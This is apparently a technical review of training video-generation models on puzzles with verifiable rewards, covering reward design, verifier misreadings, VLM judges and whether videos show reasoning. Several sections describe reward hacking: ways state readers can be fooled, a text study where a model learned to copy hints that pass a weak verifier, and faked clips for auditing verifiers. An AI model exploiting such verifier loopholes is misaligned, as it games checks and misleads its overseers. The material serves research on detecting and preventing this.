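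| What the object does | Exact match | Precision | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all ten steps correctly | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Goes wrong at step 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Goes wrong at step 7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Goes wrong at step 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

Each of the first nine steps adds 0.05 and the last adds 0.35, so the score strongly rewards finishing. A motionless clip still earns 0.20 for its unchanged background, but a clip can earn more only if the object starts along the right route. Partial credit is therefore harder to earn without progress here than in FlowFree.

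### Detours and rejected alternatives

A reward given only for reaching the goal would be the same for a ten-step route and a forty-step route. Liu and colleagues say that a model trained on such a reward reached the goal by very inefficient routes. This is plausible, but they report no figures for it, as their table of reward experiments has no row for that run.

Commercial models that nobody trained on a success measure give better evidence that a model can take detours and still pass it. In tests by Wan and colleagues, Sora 2 reached the goal in 75.0 percent of the regular mazes but matched the shortest path in only 1.4 percent. Its paths were about four times as long as the shortest path (a step deviation, or extra length, of 302.9 percent).

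Step deviation can mislead when reported alone. It is undefined when a model doesn't reach the goal, so a model that solves only a few easy mazes can look efficient. A shortcut through a wall can even make the deviation negative.

Comparing the path with a stored solution rules out detours, but it also rejects any other valid path. This isn't a problem in a maze with a single route, but it is in Trapfield, where the object crosses open ground and avoids marked cells. If the goal is three cells across and three cells up with no traps in between, there are 20 shortest paths, and exact match accepts only one of them.

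That complicates Liu and colleagues' most impressive result. On Trapfield, reinforcement learning raised exact matches from 38.9 to 90.3 percent, although the SFT model already reached the goal every time and had a step deviation of only 3.9 percent. On a grid, the smallest detour adds two steps, or 20 percent of a ten-step path. If the paths were about that long, a deviation of 3.9 percent would mean that roughly a fifth of the clips took a detour, yet 61 percent failed exact match. Many of the remaining failures probably took a path of the right length that differed from the stored one. If some of those paths crossed traps, the training fixed a real fault. But some may have been equally good solutions, and the model would then have partly learned which of several shortest paths the solver tends to choose. Counting trap crossings before and after training would help to distinguish these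 explanations.

Zhu and colleagues also compare Sokoban clips with a single stored list of moves, but one of their reported scores cannot be right. For the model after reinforcement learning, they report a precision of 34.0, a recall of 12.5 and an F1 of 29.4. A clip's F1 cannot exceed the average of its precision and recall, so the average F1 over all clips cannot exceed (34.0 + 12.5) / 2 = 23.25. Applying the usual F1 formula to the average precision and recall gives 18.3, barely above the SFT model's 17.6, so the apparent jump in Sokoban F1 is probably a misprint.

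### What the rewards produced in *Wan-R1*

Liu and colleagues compared three rewards on regular mazes. The table gives the results in percent, with the SFT model they started from in the first row.

| Training reward | Exact match | Reached the goal | Precision | Step deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.3 | 76.4 | 60.6 | 10.3 |
| Verdict of a VLM judge | 11.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 | 2.2 |
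| Exact match | 58.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 4.4 |
| Exact match and precision | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward for exact matches raised exact matches by 25 points. Adding partial credit raised them by only 2.8 points more, which would be two mazes in a test set of 72, and gave slightly worse precision and step deviation. These results, from the paper's own table, contradict its claim that exact match alone brought "limited improvement" because most clips received no reward.

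The starting success rate of 33.3 percent explains this well, since at that rate about 96 percent of groups of eight clips would contain both successes and failures. The comparison covers only regular mazes. Sokoban would have been a better test of whether partial credit was necessary, because the SFT model produced only 4.2 percent exact matches there.

On irregular mazes, which have curved paths, training made the model worse. Exact matches fell from 56.9 to 47.9 percent and precision from 71.6 to 68.4 percent, while step deviation rose from 2.4 to 8.3 percent. The share of clips that reached the goal hardly changed. The paper nevertheless says that reinforcement learning beat SFT on all maze types and metrics.

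The drop amounts to six or seven mazes if this test set also has about 72, so chance may explain part of it. In a second experiment, with training only on easy mazes, the table again shows the reinforcement-learning model doing worse on irregular mazes. On the hardest ones, it scores 20.8 percent and the other model scores 54.2 percent. But the paper's text attributes one of the other model's scores to the reinforcement-learning model, so the table's rows may be in the wrong order.

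Reward hacking does not explain the fall in the main results. A model that had found a loophole would earn a higher reward while solving fewer mazes, but applying the reward formula to these test averages shows that the reward also fell, from about 0.72 before training to 0.68 after. One possible cause is that curved paths are harder for a program to divide into steps and compare with the stored ones, which would make the reward noisy. Liu and colleagues do not explain the fall.

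A direct comparison between the two groups' trained models would help show which kind of partial credit works better, but Zhu and colleagues' results table does not include the March 2026 Wan-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The "Wan-R1" baseline in the table, which solves 31.9 percent of their mazes and none of their Sokoban levels, is an earlier model with the same name. Wan and colleagues used the name in November 2025 for a model trained only by SFT, which Liu and colleagues call "Wan-SFT" and use as their starting point.

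### High graded scores, few complete solutions

Benchmarks also give partial credit. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) introduced VBVR, a collection of 150 kinds of task with a million training clips, on which *VBVR-Pro* builds. In one task, a coloured dot has to collect a key in a maze and take it to the door of the same colour. The dot's movement counts for 30 percent of the score, collecting the key for 35, reaching the door for 25 and the correct order for 10. A video in which the dot wanders away from the start and finds nothing can score 30 percent, and one in which it collects the key and stops can score 65 percent.

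Models trained on these families of tasks do well on graded tests. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the *VBVR-Pro* benchmark, VBVR-Wan2.2, a model trained on the original collection, scored 0.517 out of 1, compared with 0.499 for Seedance 2.0 and 0.309 for Veo 3.1. A smaller model trained on the newer collection scored 0.470. Reinforcement learning with the graded scores as rewards raised its score to 0.548, compared with 0.503 after further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same tasks.

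Zhang and colleagues tested VBVR-Wan2.2 and the reinforcement-trained smaller model on VBVR-MultiStep, a set of 600 planning puzzles from the same suite. VBVR-Wan2.2 solved 11.3 percent and the smaller model 7.7 percent. They used the same relaxed criterion as for the commercial models, so the fully strict rates could only be the same or lower.

Partial credit cannot account for the whole gap, because the two sets of tasks also differ. Every puzzle in VBVR-MultiStep needs several steps. Xu and colleagues count only 47 percent of the new tasks in their collection as needing multi-step reasoning, and only 7 percent of those adapted from VBVR. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of scoring to the same clips.

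Even so, the graded averages are easy to misread. An average of about 0.5 could mean that half the clips are perfect or that every clip is half right. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an object appears at disconnected places in a maze and never follows a valid route, yet the clip scores 0.22. Reporting the share of clips with full marks alongside the average would remove much of this ambiguity.

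A graded score is still useful for comparing weak models. Wan2.2-5B and both VBVR-trained models scored zero on Zhang and colleagues' FlowFree and Sokoban tests, so these tests cannot rank them. Xu and colleagues' scores ranked eight video models in almost the same order as human raters.

Graded tests have also made it harder to judge how well skills from puzzle training transfer to other tasks. Zhu and colleagues' model scored 60.2 out of 100 on VBVR tasks outside its training, close to VBVR-Wan2.2's 61.0, but it still failed most of the FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles it had trained for. The group presents 60.2 as an improvement from 26.2, but 26.2 is the score of a different model, CogVideoX1.5. The comparison does not show that reinforcement learning produced the gain, because it lacks scores for the group's own base model and SFT checkpoint.

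### Learning from the step that failed

Jun and colleagues used the position of a clip's first error to repair clips. That position can also guide training without partial credit, as in a method Zhang and colleagues call corrective fine-tuning. After the model generates a clip that fails, the program goes back to a point shortly before the error, has the model generate four new continuations, and keeps any that solve the puzzle. It then finds the first step where a successful continuation differs from the failed clip.

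The training reuses the random noise from which the model generated the failed step. If ε⁻ is that noise and X⁺ is the successful version of the step, the model learns to predict the velocity ε⁻ − X⁺ from the mixture:

(1 − t) · X⁺ + t · ε⁻

The same noise should then lead to the successful move. Unlike GRPO's single score for the whole clip, this gives the model a specific replacement for the bad move.

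The table compares several ways to continue training the same SFT models. The figures are strict success rates in percent, and the GRPO run also used strict success as its reward.

| Further training | FlowFree | Sokoban | Planning tasks | Robot tasks | Hard Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 50.0 |
| More SFT on expert clips | 75.5 | 85.5 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 59.6 |
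| GRPO | 72.9 | 80.6 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 45.4 |
| SFT on the model's own successful clips | 83.2 | 90.1 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 61.6 |
| Corrective fine-tuning | 84.4 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

GRPO lowered all five scores. Starting its groups from the point of failure instead of the beginning of the clip helped little. Scores rose by 1.1 points on the robot tasks and fell on the other four tests. Evidently, GRPO needed more than the location of the error to learn from it.

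Training on the model's own successful clips achieved most of the gain on the four ordinary tests, where corrective fine-tuning added 0.1 to 2.4 points. The clear advantage of corrective fine-tuning was on hard Sokoban levels, where it scored 78.2 percent compared with 61.6 percent.

GRPO can learn from a strict reward despite its poor result in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, since Zhu and colleagues' sparse run on Maze improved steadily. Zhu and colleagues used groups of 16 clips, while Zhang and colleagues used groups of four with a model that already solved most of the training puzzles. If a model solves a puzzle 85 percent of the time, all four clips succeed in about half of the groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Zhang and colleagues added harder puzzles to counter this, but larger groups might also have helped.

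Correct answers from a solver worked much worse than the model's own corrections. On FlowFree, the solver supplied corrections for 2.8 times as many puzzles, yet success fell to 48.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues argue that the solver's continuations differ too much from what the model would generate itself, so training on them disrupts its ability to make videos. Corrective fine-tuning therefore depends on the model occasionally finding a solution from the point of failure, which brings back a milder form of the sparse-reward problem. It also depends on the verifier, because the model is trained to imitate any illegal continuation the verifier accepts.

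## Errors in reading the video, by programs and by learned judges

An exact rule can still give the wrong result if the pixels are misread. In FlowFree, a path with a gap breaks the rules, but the verifier checks only a grid of colours that the state reader has estimated from a frame. If the state reader fills in the gap, the verifier passes the broken path.

If the reader mistakes a good clip for a bad one, the model loses a reward it should have received, and training pushes it away from the drawing style that caused the mistake. If the reader mistakes a bad clip for a good one, training reinforces the style that caused the mistake. Random errors of either kind mostly add noise. An error that recurs whenever the picture has a certain look is more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that look.

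### What could fool each state reader

The failures in this part are inferences from how each method works, except where the text names a source for them.

An object tracker, such as the one Liu and colleagues use, records the centre of one object from frame to frame. If the model draws a second agent that jumps straight to the goal, the tracker may keep following the original and miss the copy. If the agent fades out near a goal marker of a similar colour, the tracker may settle on the marker and report an arrival. The tracker also does not record the object's size, so a large ball can overlap a wall while its centre stays in the corridor. Newman and colleagues complained about the opposite error, in which a small tracking slip makes a correct video fail.

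Template matching slides a small stored picture, such as a Sokoban box, across the frame and returns the position where it fits best. It returns a position even when the box has vanished, so the program needs a minimum similarity. A low minimum lets a faint ghost of a box on a target count as a box, while a high one makes the program miss real boxes that the model has redrawn slightly.

Colour segmentation keeps every pixel within a chosen range of hue, saturation and brightness, so it also picks up anything else of that colour. Xu and colleagues document some evidence of this, though in the code that draws their figures rather than in their scorers. To plot the route of a green agent, they kept only the largest green patch in each frame, because compression artefacts and leftover colour from the maze's fixed markers could also match. They also filled in isolated frames where detection failed.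 Keeping the largest patch is sensible, but it would also delete a smaller second agent.

Zhu and colleagues read FlowFree boards by the mean colour of each cell. Suppose the background is black, (0, 0, 0), the path is red, (255, 0, 0), and the program assigns each cell to the nearest colour. A cell with only 60 percent of its area painted red averages (153, 0, 0), which is closer to red than to black, so the program would count it as filled even if the unpainted 40 percent were a strip that cuts the path in two. A cell that is half red and half blue averages about (128, 0, 128), which is purple, so on a board with a purple path the program could count that cell as purple even though it contains no purple paint.

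For mazes, the same group uses a change mask, which marks the pixels that differ between the first and last frames and treats them as the drawn path, whatever changed them. A grey smudge could bridge a gap in the path, and a path in a pale colour could fall below the threshold and disappear. If the whole background darkens, the mask may cover the entire maze, including the walls, and a correct solution would fail. One of Xu and colleagues' experiments, described below, shows that this kind of darkening does happen in training.

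### Scoring programs with several cross-checks

A checker can guard against misreading by measuring several things that should agree. Xu and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of the 100 tasks in their benchmark. The programs find objects by colour and outline, read digits and labels with text recognition, and follow objects across frames. They then grade the extracted colours, shapes, positions and counts, so a correct answer does not fail for being a few pixels off.

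In a task where two objects have to move to matching outlines, the score for each object is a product of four parts:

transport = path and endpoint × share of frames tracked × no teleporting × realistic duration

The program gives no credit for frames in which the tracker loses an object, so an object lost for half the clip loses about half its score. In another task, where objects drop into cups of liquid, the program also checks that each cup's column holds at most one object and that the objects keep their size. These checks would catch many duplicated or fading objects.

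The cross-checks are only as strict as their weights. In the maze where an agent collects a key and takes it to a door, the formula is:

score = trajectory × (0.4 + 0.6 × wall) × (0.4 + 0.6 × key)

The trajectory part averages closeness to the best path, continuity and coverage of that path. The wall term is 1 − 0.15 × (wall cells entered), with a floor of 0.4. Xu and colleagues write that a violation of a constraint "sharply reduces" the score. Skipping the key does, multiplying the score by 0.55. But entering one wall cell multiplies it by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.91, a loss of 9 percent, and from the fourth wall cell on the factor stays at 0.64. A shortcut through a wall can also lower the trajectory part if it leaves the best path. Even so, the penalty for a single wall crossing is small, whether the program misread a position or the video really cheated.

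### How well the programs agree with people

To test the scorers, the group took one puzzle from each task, generated a video with each of eight models, and formed all 28 pairs of models. Ten people rated both videos in each of the 2,800 pairs on a four-level scale from fully correct to complete failure. Each pair of ratings became one of four verdicts: one video wins, the other wins, they tie as failures, or they tie at a higher level. The group converted the automatic scores into the same verdicts and calculated the share of people who agreed with each automatic verdict.

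The scoring programs agreed with more than 60 percent of the human votes. Used as VLM judges, GPT-5.5 agreed with 54 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 52 percent. Because people also disagree with each other, the group estimates the highest achievable agreement at 77 percent.

This is good evidence that the programs match human opinion better than the judges do, but weaker evidence that the programs are safe to use as rewards. Most of the videos were complete failures, so much of an evaluator's agreement with people comes from recognising that two bad videos are both bad. The figure does not show how often a program gives a high score to a video that people rate as a failure, which is the error that training would exploit. The eight models had also not been trained against the scorers, so their videos contain few exploits that look deliberate.

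The examples of disagreement show that VLM judges score some wrong videos too high and some correct ones too low. In a colour-mixing task, a ball came out the wrong colour. Three leading VLMs gave the video at least 0.80 out of 1, while the program gave it 0.40. In a pattern-completion task, the program gave a correct answer 0.94, while the judges gave it between 0.24 and 0.80.

Learned judges can also give the same video different scores. Xu and colleagues ran six VLM judges twice on the same videos, with the randomness setting at zero. The scores changed for 55 to 93 percent of the videos, by at most 0.09 to 0.22 on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on the judge. Even changes this small matter in GRPO, which magnifies tiny differences within a group. If all the videos for a prompt are equally good, variation in the judge's scores alone determines which ones training reinforces.

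The scoring programs gave identical scores every time, but consistent scores can still be wrong. A program that misreads a half-painted cell will misread it the same way on every run, which makes the mistake easier for a model to learn.

### Training on a program's score and on a judge's score

Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward. They started with a 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 model already trained on their puzzles and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 50 tasks. One run used the scoring programs as its reward, and the other used a VLM, Qwen3.6-27B. The runs were otherwise the same, and neither had a KL penalty. The table gives the scores out of 1, with further SFT on the same puzzles for comparison.

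| Further training | The 50 training tasks | 50 other tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.300 | 0.470 |
| SFT | 0.679 | 0.328 | 0.503 |
| VLM judge as reward | 0.671 | 0.345 | 0.508 |
| Scoring programs as reward | 0.719 | 0.377 | 0.548 |

The scoring programs performed better than the learned judge and required less compute. Training for 2,200 steps on 128 GPUs took 5.1 days with the programs and 8.3 days with the judge, which occupied half of the GPU memory.

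The comparison favours the programs in one way, though, because the group measured success with the same scoring programs that supplied the reward. On the training tasks, any loophole the model had found would therefore count as progress. The 50 other tasks are a fairer test because the model never trained on them and each has its own program. The lead there was 0.032. But those programs share methods such as colour segmentation, so a drawing style that wrongly gets a high score from one may also get it from others. The group did not repeat its human study on the models after reinforcement learning.

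Part of the lead also depends on how the models generated their test videos. Both reinforcement-trained models used the sampling method they had trained with, which adds noise, while the SFT model used its standard noise-free method. When the reinforcement-trained models also used the noise-free method, their overall scores fell to 0.522 for the model trained on the programs' scores and 0.497 for the one trained on the judge's. The judge-trained model then did no better than the SFT model.

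Xu and colleagues report no reward hacking in the run with scoring programs. In the run with the VLM judge, they found that the white backgrounds of the generated videos began to turn grey around step 400. The tint was strongest at step 500 and had largely gone by step 600. The foreground objects still behaved mostly correctly, and the judge did not reliably lower its score for the tint. This looks more like unchecked drift than hacking, since a tint that earned extra reward should have persisted.

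### A judge that gave full marks to a broken video

Training on a judge's score went much worse in *Wan-R1*, where it cut exact matches on regular mazes from 33.3 to 11.1 percent. Training with a reward based on tracked paths raised them from 33.3 to 61.1 percent. Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller and older VLM, as the judge.

Liu and colleagues also show a video with visible glitches that the judge gave a full score of 1.0. Its written analysis described the agent's movement as smooth, with "no glitches, noise, or artifacts present". They think the judge responded to general signs of a solution, such as a visible agent, a recognisable maze and movement towards a goal.

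The result may well be reward hacking, as they call it, but part of the definition is that the judge's scores rise during training, and they do not report whether this happened. The figures could also be explained by random updates, which can ruin a model without any exploit if there are enough of them. If the judge gave nearly every video full marks, most groups would teach the model nothing, and the few remaining differences in score would be close to random. A plot of the judge's average score over training would help to distinguish the two explanations.

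The larger judge in Xu and colleagues' experiment produced a small gain across 50 tasks, while the smaller one seriously hurt performance on mazes, where success depends on a few exact positions. The two experiments therefore do not show that a VLM reward always fails. They used different judges and different tasks, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

Replacing the judge's verdict with a similarity measure does not remove the learned part. For robot navigation, Liu and colleagues had no grid to compare with, only a reference video from a robot that a person steered to the target. They passed each frame of both videos through a fixed image-recognition network and compared the resulting features:

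reward = 0.5 × frame similarity + 0.2 × timing + 0.3 × endpoint similarity

They describe this as a reward without a learned judge, but the network that turns frames into features is learned. The formula also gives a lot of credit for standing still. The endpoint term averages the similarity of the first and last frames to the reference, and the first frame already matches because the model receives it as input. Suppose the frames of a motionless video have an average similarity of 0.8 and the last frame has 0.7, which makes the endpoint term 0.85. The timing term is about 0.5 if the robot in the reference moves steadily. The reward is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.76.

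The trained model does not seem to have used that shortcut. A different program reconstructed the camera's path from each generated video and compared it with the robot's measured path. The trained model's average and endpoint errors were roughly half those of the original model, and lower than those of the SFT model. This is more convincing than a rise in the reward would be, because the test measured something that the reward did not.

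### Rising acceptance, falling correctness

None of the video experiments measures how a known loophole in the verifier affects the true success rate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) measured this with text in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is training on a program's verdicts.

In their task, the prompt gives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a table that replaces each digit with a pair. The correct answer is the full string of 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten contain an error, so copying the hint passes the check without solving the task. Checking only the last two digits closely resembles checking only the final frame of a video.

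They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent copied hints and 40 percent answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 answers in each. The table shows averages over five runs, in percent.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5 | 99.4 |
| Correct | 30.5 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 56.2 | 97.8 |

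Progress would have looked nearly perfect from the reward alone. The same happened with a different starting mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 percent.

Correct answers and copied hints earn the same reward, so it is not obvious why the hints should win. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this. Let G be the correct outputs, H the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and N the rejected ones, and let q be the share of H among accepted outputs. For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. In an idealised version of training with exact, continuous updates, q grows exactly when:

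(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The product on the left is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. In a maze, for example, learning to move the marker to the goal might help wall-crossing clips more than correct ones. The squared term is never negative, and it grows with q because common errors contribute more to the updates, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely.

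The share of accepted outputs that are wrong at the start matters for the same reason. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout when that share was 10 percent, rose and then fell when it was 30 percent, and fell from the beginning when it was 50 percent.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot show whether this is happening. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the prompts, outputs, rewards and updates would be the same whether every accepted output was correct or half were wrong. An alarm would need outside information about correctness to distinguish these cases.

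In one experiment, researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and used the results to push the model away from wrong answers that had been accepted. Correctness reached 95.2 percent, compared with 97.2 percent when they checked every accepted answer.

The argument about the training record carries over to video because it does not depend on what the outputs are. A saved clip may show a marker going through a wall, but a person who watches it and marks it wrong is adding the outside information that the proof requires. The size of the collapse does not carry over, because the group placed a ready-made exploit in every prompt and taught the model to use it before GRPO began. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output, but trackers and exact path matching can easily reject one.

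The starting conditions are plausible, however. The starting share of accepted errors, 56 percent, is within the 50 to 77 percent range in the VIPER results for six video models judged on outcome alone.

### Learned scores for video quality

Outside puzzles, the reward often comes from a network trained on human preferences. These rewards fail under optimisation in a similar way. For example, *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model may produce flicker or camera shake when the reward for motion is too strong.

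Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the opposite failure in *CORE*. They trained Wan2.1, a text-to-video model, against a fixed reward network that scores the compressed video while it is still noisy. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but a standard measure of motion fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. The consistency of the main subject improved slightly, which is easy when little happens in the video. By step 500, the network scored generated videos above real ones.

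They attribute this to the generator having moved away from the videos used to train the reward network, into a region where the network's scores meant little. To fix this, they keep retraining the scoring part of the network on the generator's latest videos, with ten updates for every generator update. The scoring part also trains on pairs of better and worse real videos, so that it can't succeed just by telling real videos from generated ones. Additional terms in the training objective keep the generator close to real videos.

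The remedy prevented the collapse. After 600 steps, the average of six quality measures was 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original model. But the gain came entirely from the motion measure. The other five fell by about half a point on average, with image quality falling from 67.9 to 64.4. Retraining the reward network without the extra terms was not enough either. In one such run, the motion score fell to 16.7 by step 450.

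Su and colleagues also report the best total in their comparison on VBench, a set of video-quality tests, at 84.92. But VBench counts quality four times as heavily as agreement with the prompt, and with that weighting their own two scores give 84.76, slightly below the second-ranked method's 84.78. The evidence that retraining avoids collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces the best videos.

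### Auditing a verifier before training

A developer can find many of these errors before any training starts, with three kinds of test video.

Running the verifier on reference videos of correct solutions shows how often it rejects good work. The puzzle generator can make thousands of these videos, so the test takes almost no effort. It is more useful if the videos are also altered in harmless ways, such as a slightly darker picture, a shift of one pixel, mild blur or heavier compression. Passing them through the video model's own compression and decompression would make them look more like its output. The verdict should stay the same after any of these changes.

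Human labels on generated videos show how often the verifier accepts bad work, as in the robot test by Zhang and colleagues. The overall rate of agreement with people can be misleading. Suppose 5 of 100 generated clips are correct, and the verifier accepts those 5 and 5 wrong ones. It agrees with people on 95 percent of the clips, yet half of the clips it rewards are wrong. The number to report is the share of accepted clips that people reject, which is also the starting share of errors in Moya and colleagues' theory.

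To estimate that share, people should label mainly accepted clips. If the model rarely succeeds, they may have to generate thousands of clips to find a few hundred that pass. The sample has to be fairly large because, even if people find no errors in 100 randomly chosen accepted clips, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 300 clips without an error, it could be as high as about 1 percent.

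Even a large random sample will miss exploits that the untrained model almost never produces, such as a fully coloured maze. Deliberately faked solutions can cover these. The generator already knows the layout of each puzzle, so a programmer can have it draw a clip with exactly one fault. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a test of this kind. For the puzzles and state readers discussed here, a set of fakes could include these clips:

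| Faked clip | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|
| Every corridor of the maze coloured | No rule against branching |
| A second marker that appears on the goal | A tracker that follows only one object |
| A grey smudge across a gap in the path | A change mask that ignores colour |
| A FlowFree cell with an unpainted strip across it | Mean cell colour |
| A box that fades out and reappears on its target | Template matching, and rules about moves |
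| The starting picture, held still | Credit for doing nothing |

A graded reward should score each fake below honest but unfinished attempts at the same puzzle, not just below 1. Zhu and colleagues' Sokoban reward would fail this test when a box teleports. If a fake scores higher than an honest attempt, the reward needs another rule or a different weighting before the first run.

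## Whether a valid video shows reasoning

In a Sokoban clip that passes the strictest check, the worker pushes every box onto a target, every move is legal, and the walls stay in place. Even so, the model may not have worked out the moves. It may have reproduced the solution to a similar puzzle in its training videos, or succeeded by luck after many attempts. It may also have learned a tendency that happens to suit the test puzzles. For example, the generator that Zhu and colleagues use puts the start and goal of each maze in opposite corners, so a tendency to move towards the far corner would help in every maze.

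### Two views of a valid video

One view is that a valid sequence of steps is the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues describe a generated video as a "temporally ordered chain of visual states", comparable to the steps a language model writes out. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that models can use images and videos to solve problems, not only to display solutions found by other means.

The opposing view is that the video is only an output, and researchers have to test separately how the model produced it. Zhang and colleagues lean toward this view when they say that the usual training methods lead video models to "mimic solutions rather than solve problems". Liu and colleagues criticize SFT in similar terms.

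This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on other mazes, but not to someone who only needs a route through one maze, because a valid clip supplies the route. A model that relies on a habit may fail on a maze in different colours, which a person who has worked out how to solve mazes could still solve. The view that the video is the reasoning also suggests that the model gets from each frame to the next in the order the clip shows, which researchers can test.

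### The ending can form before the middle

Most video models generate frames jointly, denoising the whole clip at once, so each frame can draw on all the others at every step, including later ones. The last frame can therefore take shape early, and the model can fit the middle of the clip to it. This may be why so many of the jointly generated Sokoban clips in Zhang and colleagues' strict test ended correctly after illegal moves. On FlowFree, joint generation had a strict success rate of 1.1 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for frame-wise generation, though that test's fixed drawing order probably suits a model that generates frames in order.

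In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) decoded the model's estimate of the finished clip at each denoising step. In an early estimate for a maze, several faint routes appear at once, and all but one fade in later steps. In tic-tac-toe, several cells are marked before only one remains. The group inspected 200 examples by hand and found several candidate solutions in 72 percent of them. They concluded that the model reasons along the denoising steps, not from frame to frame, and called this "chain-of-steps".

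These pictures do not prove that the model searches through alternatives. Training minimises the squared error of the network's predictions, and the estimate with the lowest expected error is an average:

best estimate of the clip = average of x(0), given x(t) and the prompt

If two routes are equally likely at that stage, the average shows both at half strength, even if the model never compares them. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are coherent, unlike ordinary blur, and more common in a model trained on puzzles than in general video models. But an average of plausible solutions would also look coherent, and puzzle training gives a model more plausible solutions to average.

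The group also tested the effect of adding noise during generation. Replacing the whole clip with noise at a single denoising step reduced the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame with noise at every step reduced it much less. If the model derived each frame from the one before, a ruined frame should have seriously damaged the rest of the clip, so the smaller drop is good evidence against a literal chain of frames. The larger drop is weaker evidence about reasoning, because replacing the whole clip destroys everything the model has produced so far, which would harm any video generated this way, including one of a landscape.

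Newman and colleagues found that the starting noise largely determines the route through a maze. They added noise back to partly finished clips and had the model complete them again. By their measure, the new motion differed from the old by at most 25 percent, compared with 68 percent for clips that started from different noise. This makes a long search during denoising unlikely. But they used general video models, while Wang and colleagues mainly studied one trained on puzzles, which may explore more alternatives. In both studies, the models determine the route for the whole clip at once instead of move by move.

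### Bouncing balls and long chains of events

Some problems require a long series of calculations in which each depends on the last. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated denoising can perform such a series. They trained models to continue videos of identical balls bouncing without friction in a box. With five balls, each collision affects later ones, so the collisions have to be worked out in order. A single ball bounces only off the walls, so a formula gives its position at any later time. The one-ball videos were as long as the five-ball videos, to control for length.

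To measure errors, the group read the balls' positions and velocities from a generated frame, simulated five frames ahead, and compared the result with the corresponding generated frame. This avoids penalising every later frame for one early mistake.

With five balls, the joint model's error rose as the videos got longer, while the error of a model that generated the frames in order, four at a time, stayed nearly flat. With one ball, the two models did about equally well at every length. The joint model improved with more denoising steps up to about 50, but 100 or 200 steps did not consistently help. Deepening the network from 10 to 30 layers helped more than widening it. The joint model's typical faults resemble those in Sokoban, with balls that split, merge or pass through one another.

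Flow matching suggests why extra denoising steps may not help. At every step, the network's prediction gives an estimate of the finished clip. Once the starting frames fix the balls' positions and velocities, only one video is correct, so a network that made exact predictions would produce the whole video in one pass, and later passes could add nothing. That pass would have to work out every collision, but it has a fixed number of layers, while the number of collisions grows with the length of the video. Diaz Chao and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument. If a network of fixed depth could make exact predictions, a computation of fixed depth could also predict the state of the balls at any later time. Under standard but unproved assumptions in complexity theory, that is impossible in general for problems of this kind.

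The proof assumes nearly exact predictions and a single correct video. Real networks make mistakes, which later denoising steps may correct. Many puzzles also have several solutions, and denoising may help the model choose between them. The results on mazes and on bouncing balls are compatible because denoising could narrow down the candidates even if it cannot follow arbitrarily long chains of events.

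Generating frames in order does not solve the whole problem either. A ball's next position depends on the recent past, but to choose the right first turn in a maze, the model has to look ahead for dead ends before it has drawn any later frames. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by letting the model form and revise a coarse plan before it draws the details. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, compared with joint generation, the method raised strict success from 1.1 to 11.6 percent on FlowFree but lowered it from 50.8 to 45.9 percent on Sokoban.

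Even in models that generate frames in order, repeated denoising may do little to determine what happens next. In *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of such models compute nearly the same features at every denoising step. They built a model that does this computation once per frame and repeats only the rendering. It was faster than strong comparable models, and its videos were at least as good.

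When a model generates all of a clip's frames together, the clip is more like a finished answer than like the written steps leading to it. The view that the video is the reasoning better fits models that generate one frame at a time, because they use earlier frames to produce later ones.

### Tampering with the intermediate images

A more direct test of whether a model uses its intermediate states is to alter them and see whether the answer changes. Xu and colleagues did this with a model that alternates between generating text and still images. It does not generate video, so the results apply to video models only by analogy. The table gives the model's scores out of 1.

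| Change at test time | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Instruction reworded | 0.640 |
| Task description removed from the instruction | 0.317 |
| Input image flipped or turned upside down | 0.613 |
| Input image removed | 0.064 |
| Intermediate text removed | 0.533 |
| Intermediate text contradicted | 0.530 |
| Intermediate images corrupted with noise | 0.190 |
| Intermediate images removed | 0.099 |

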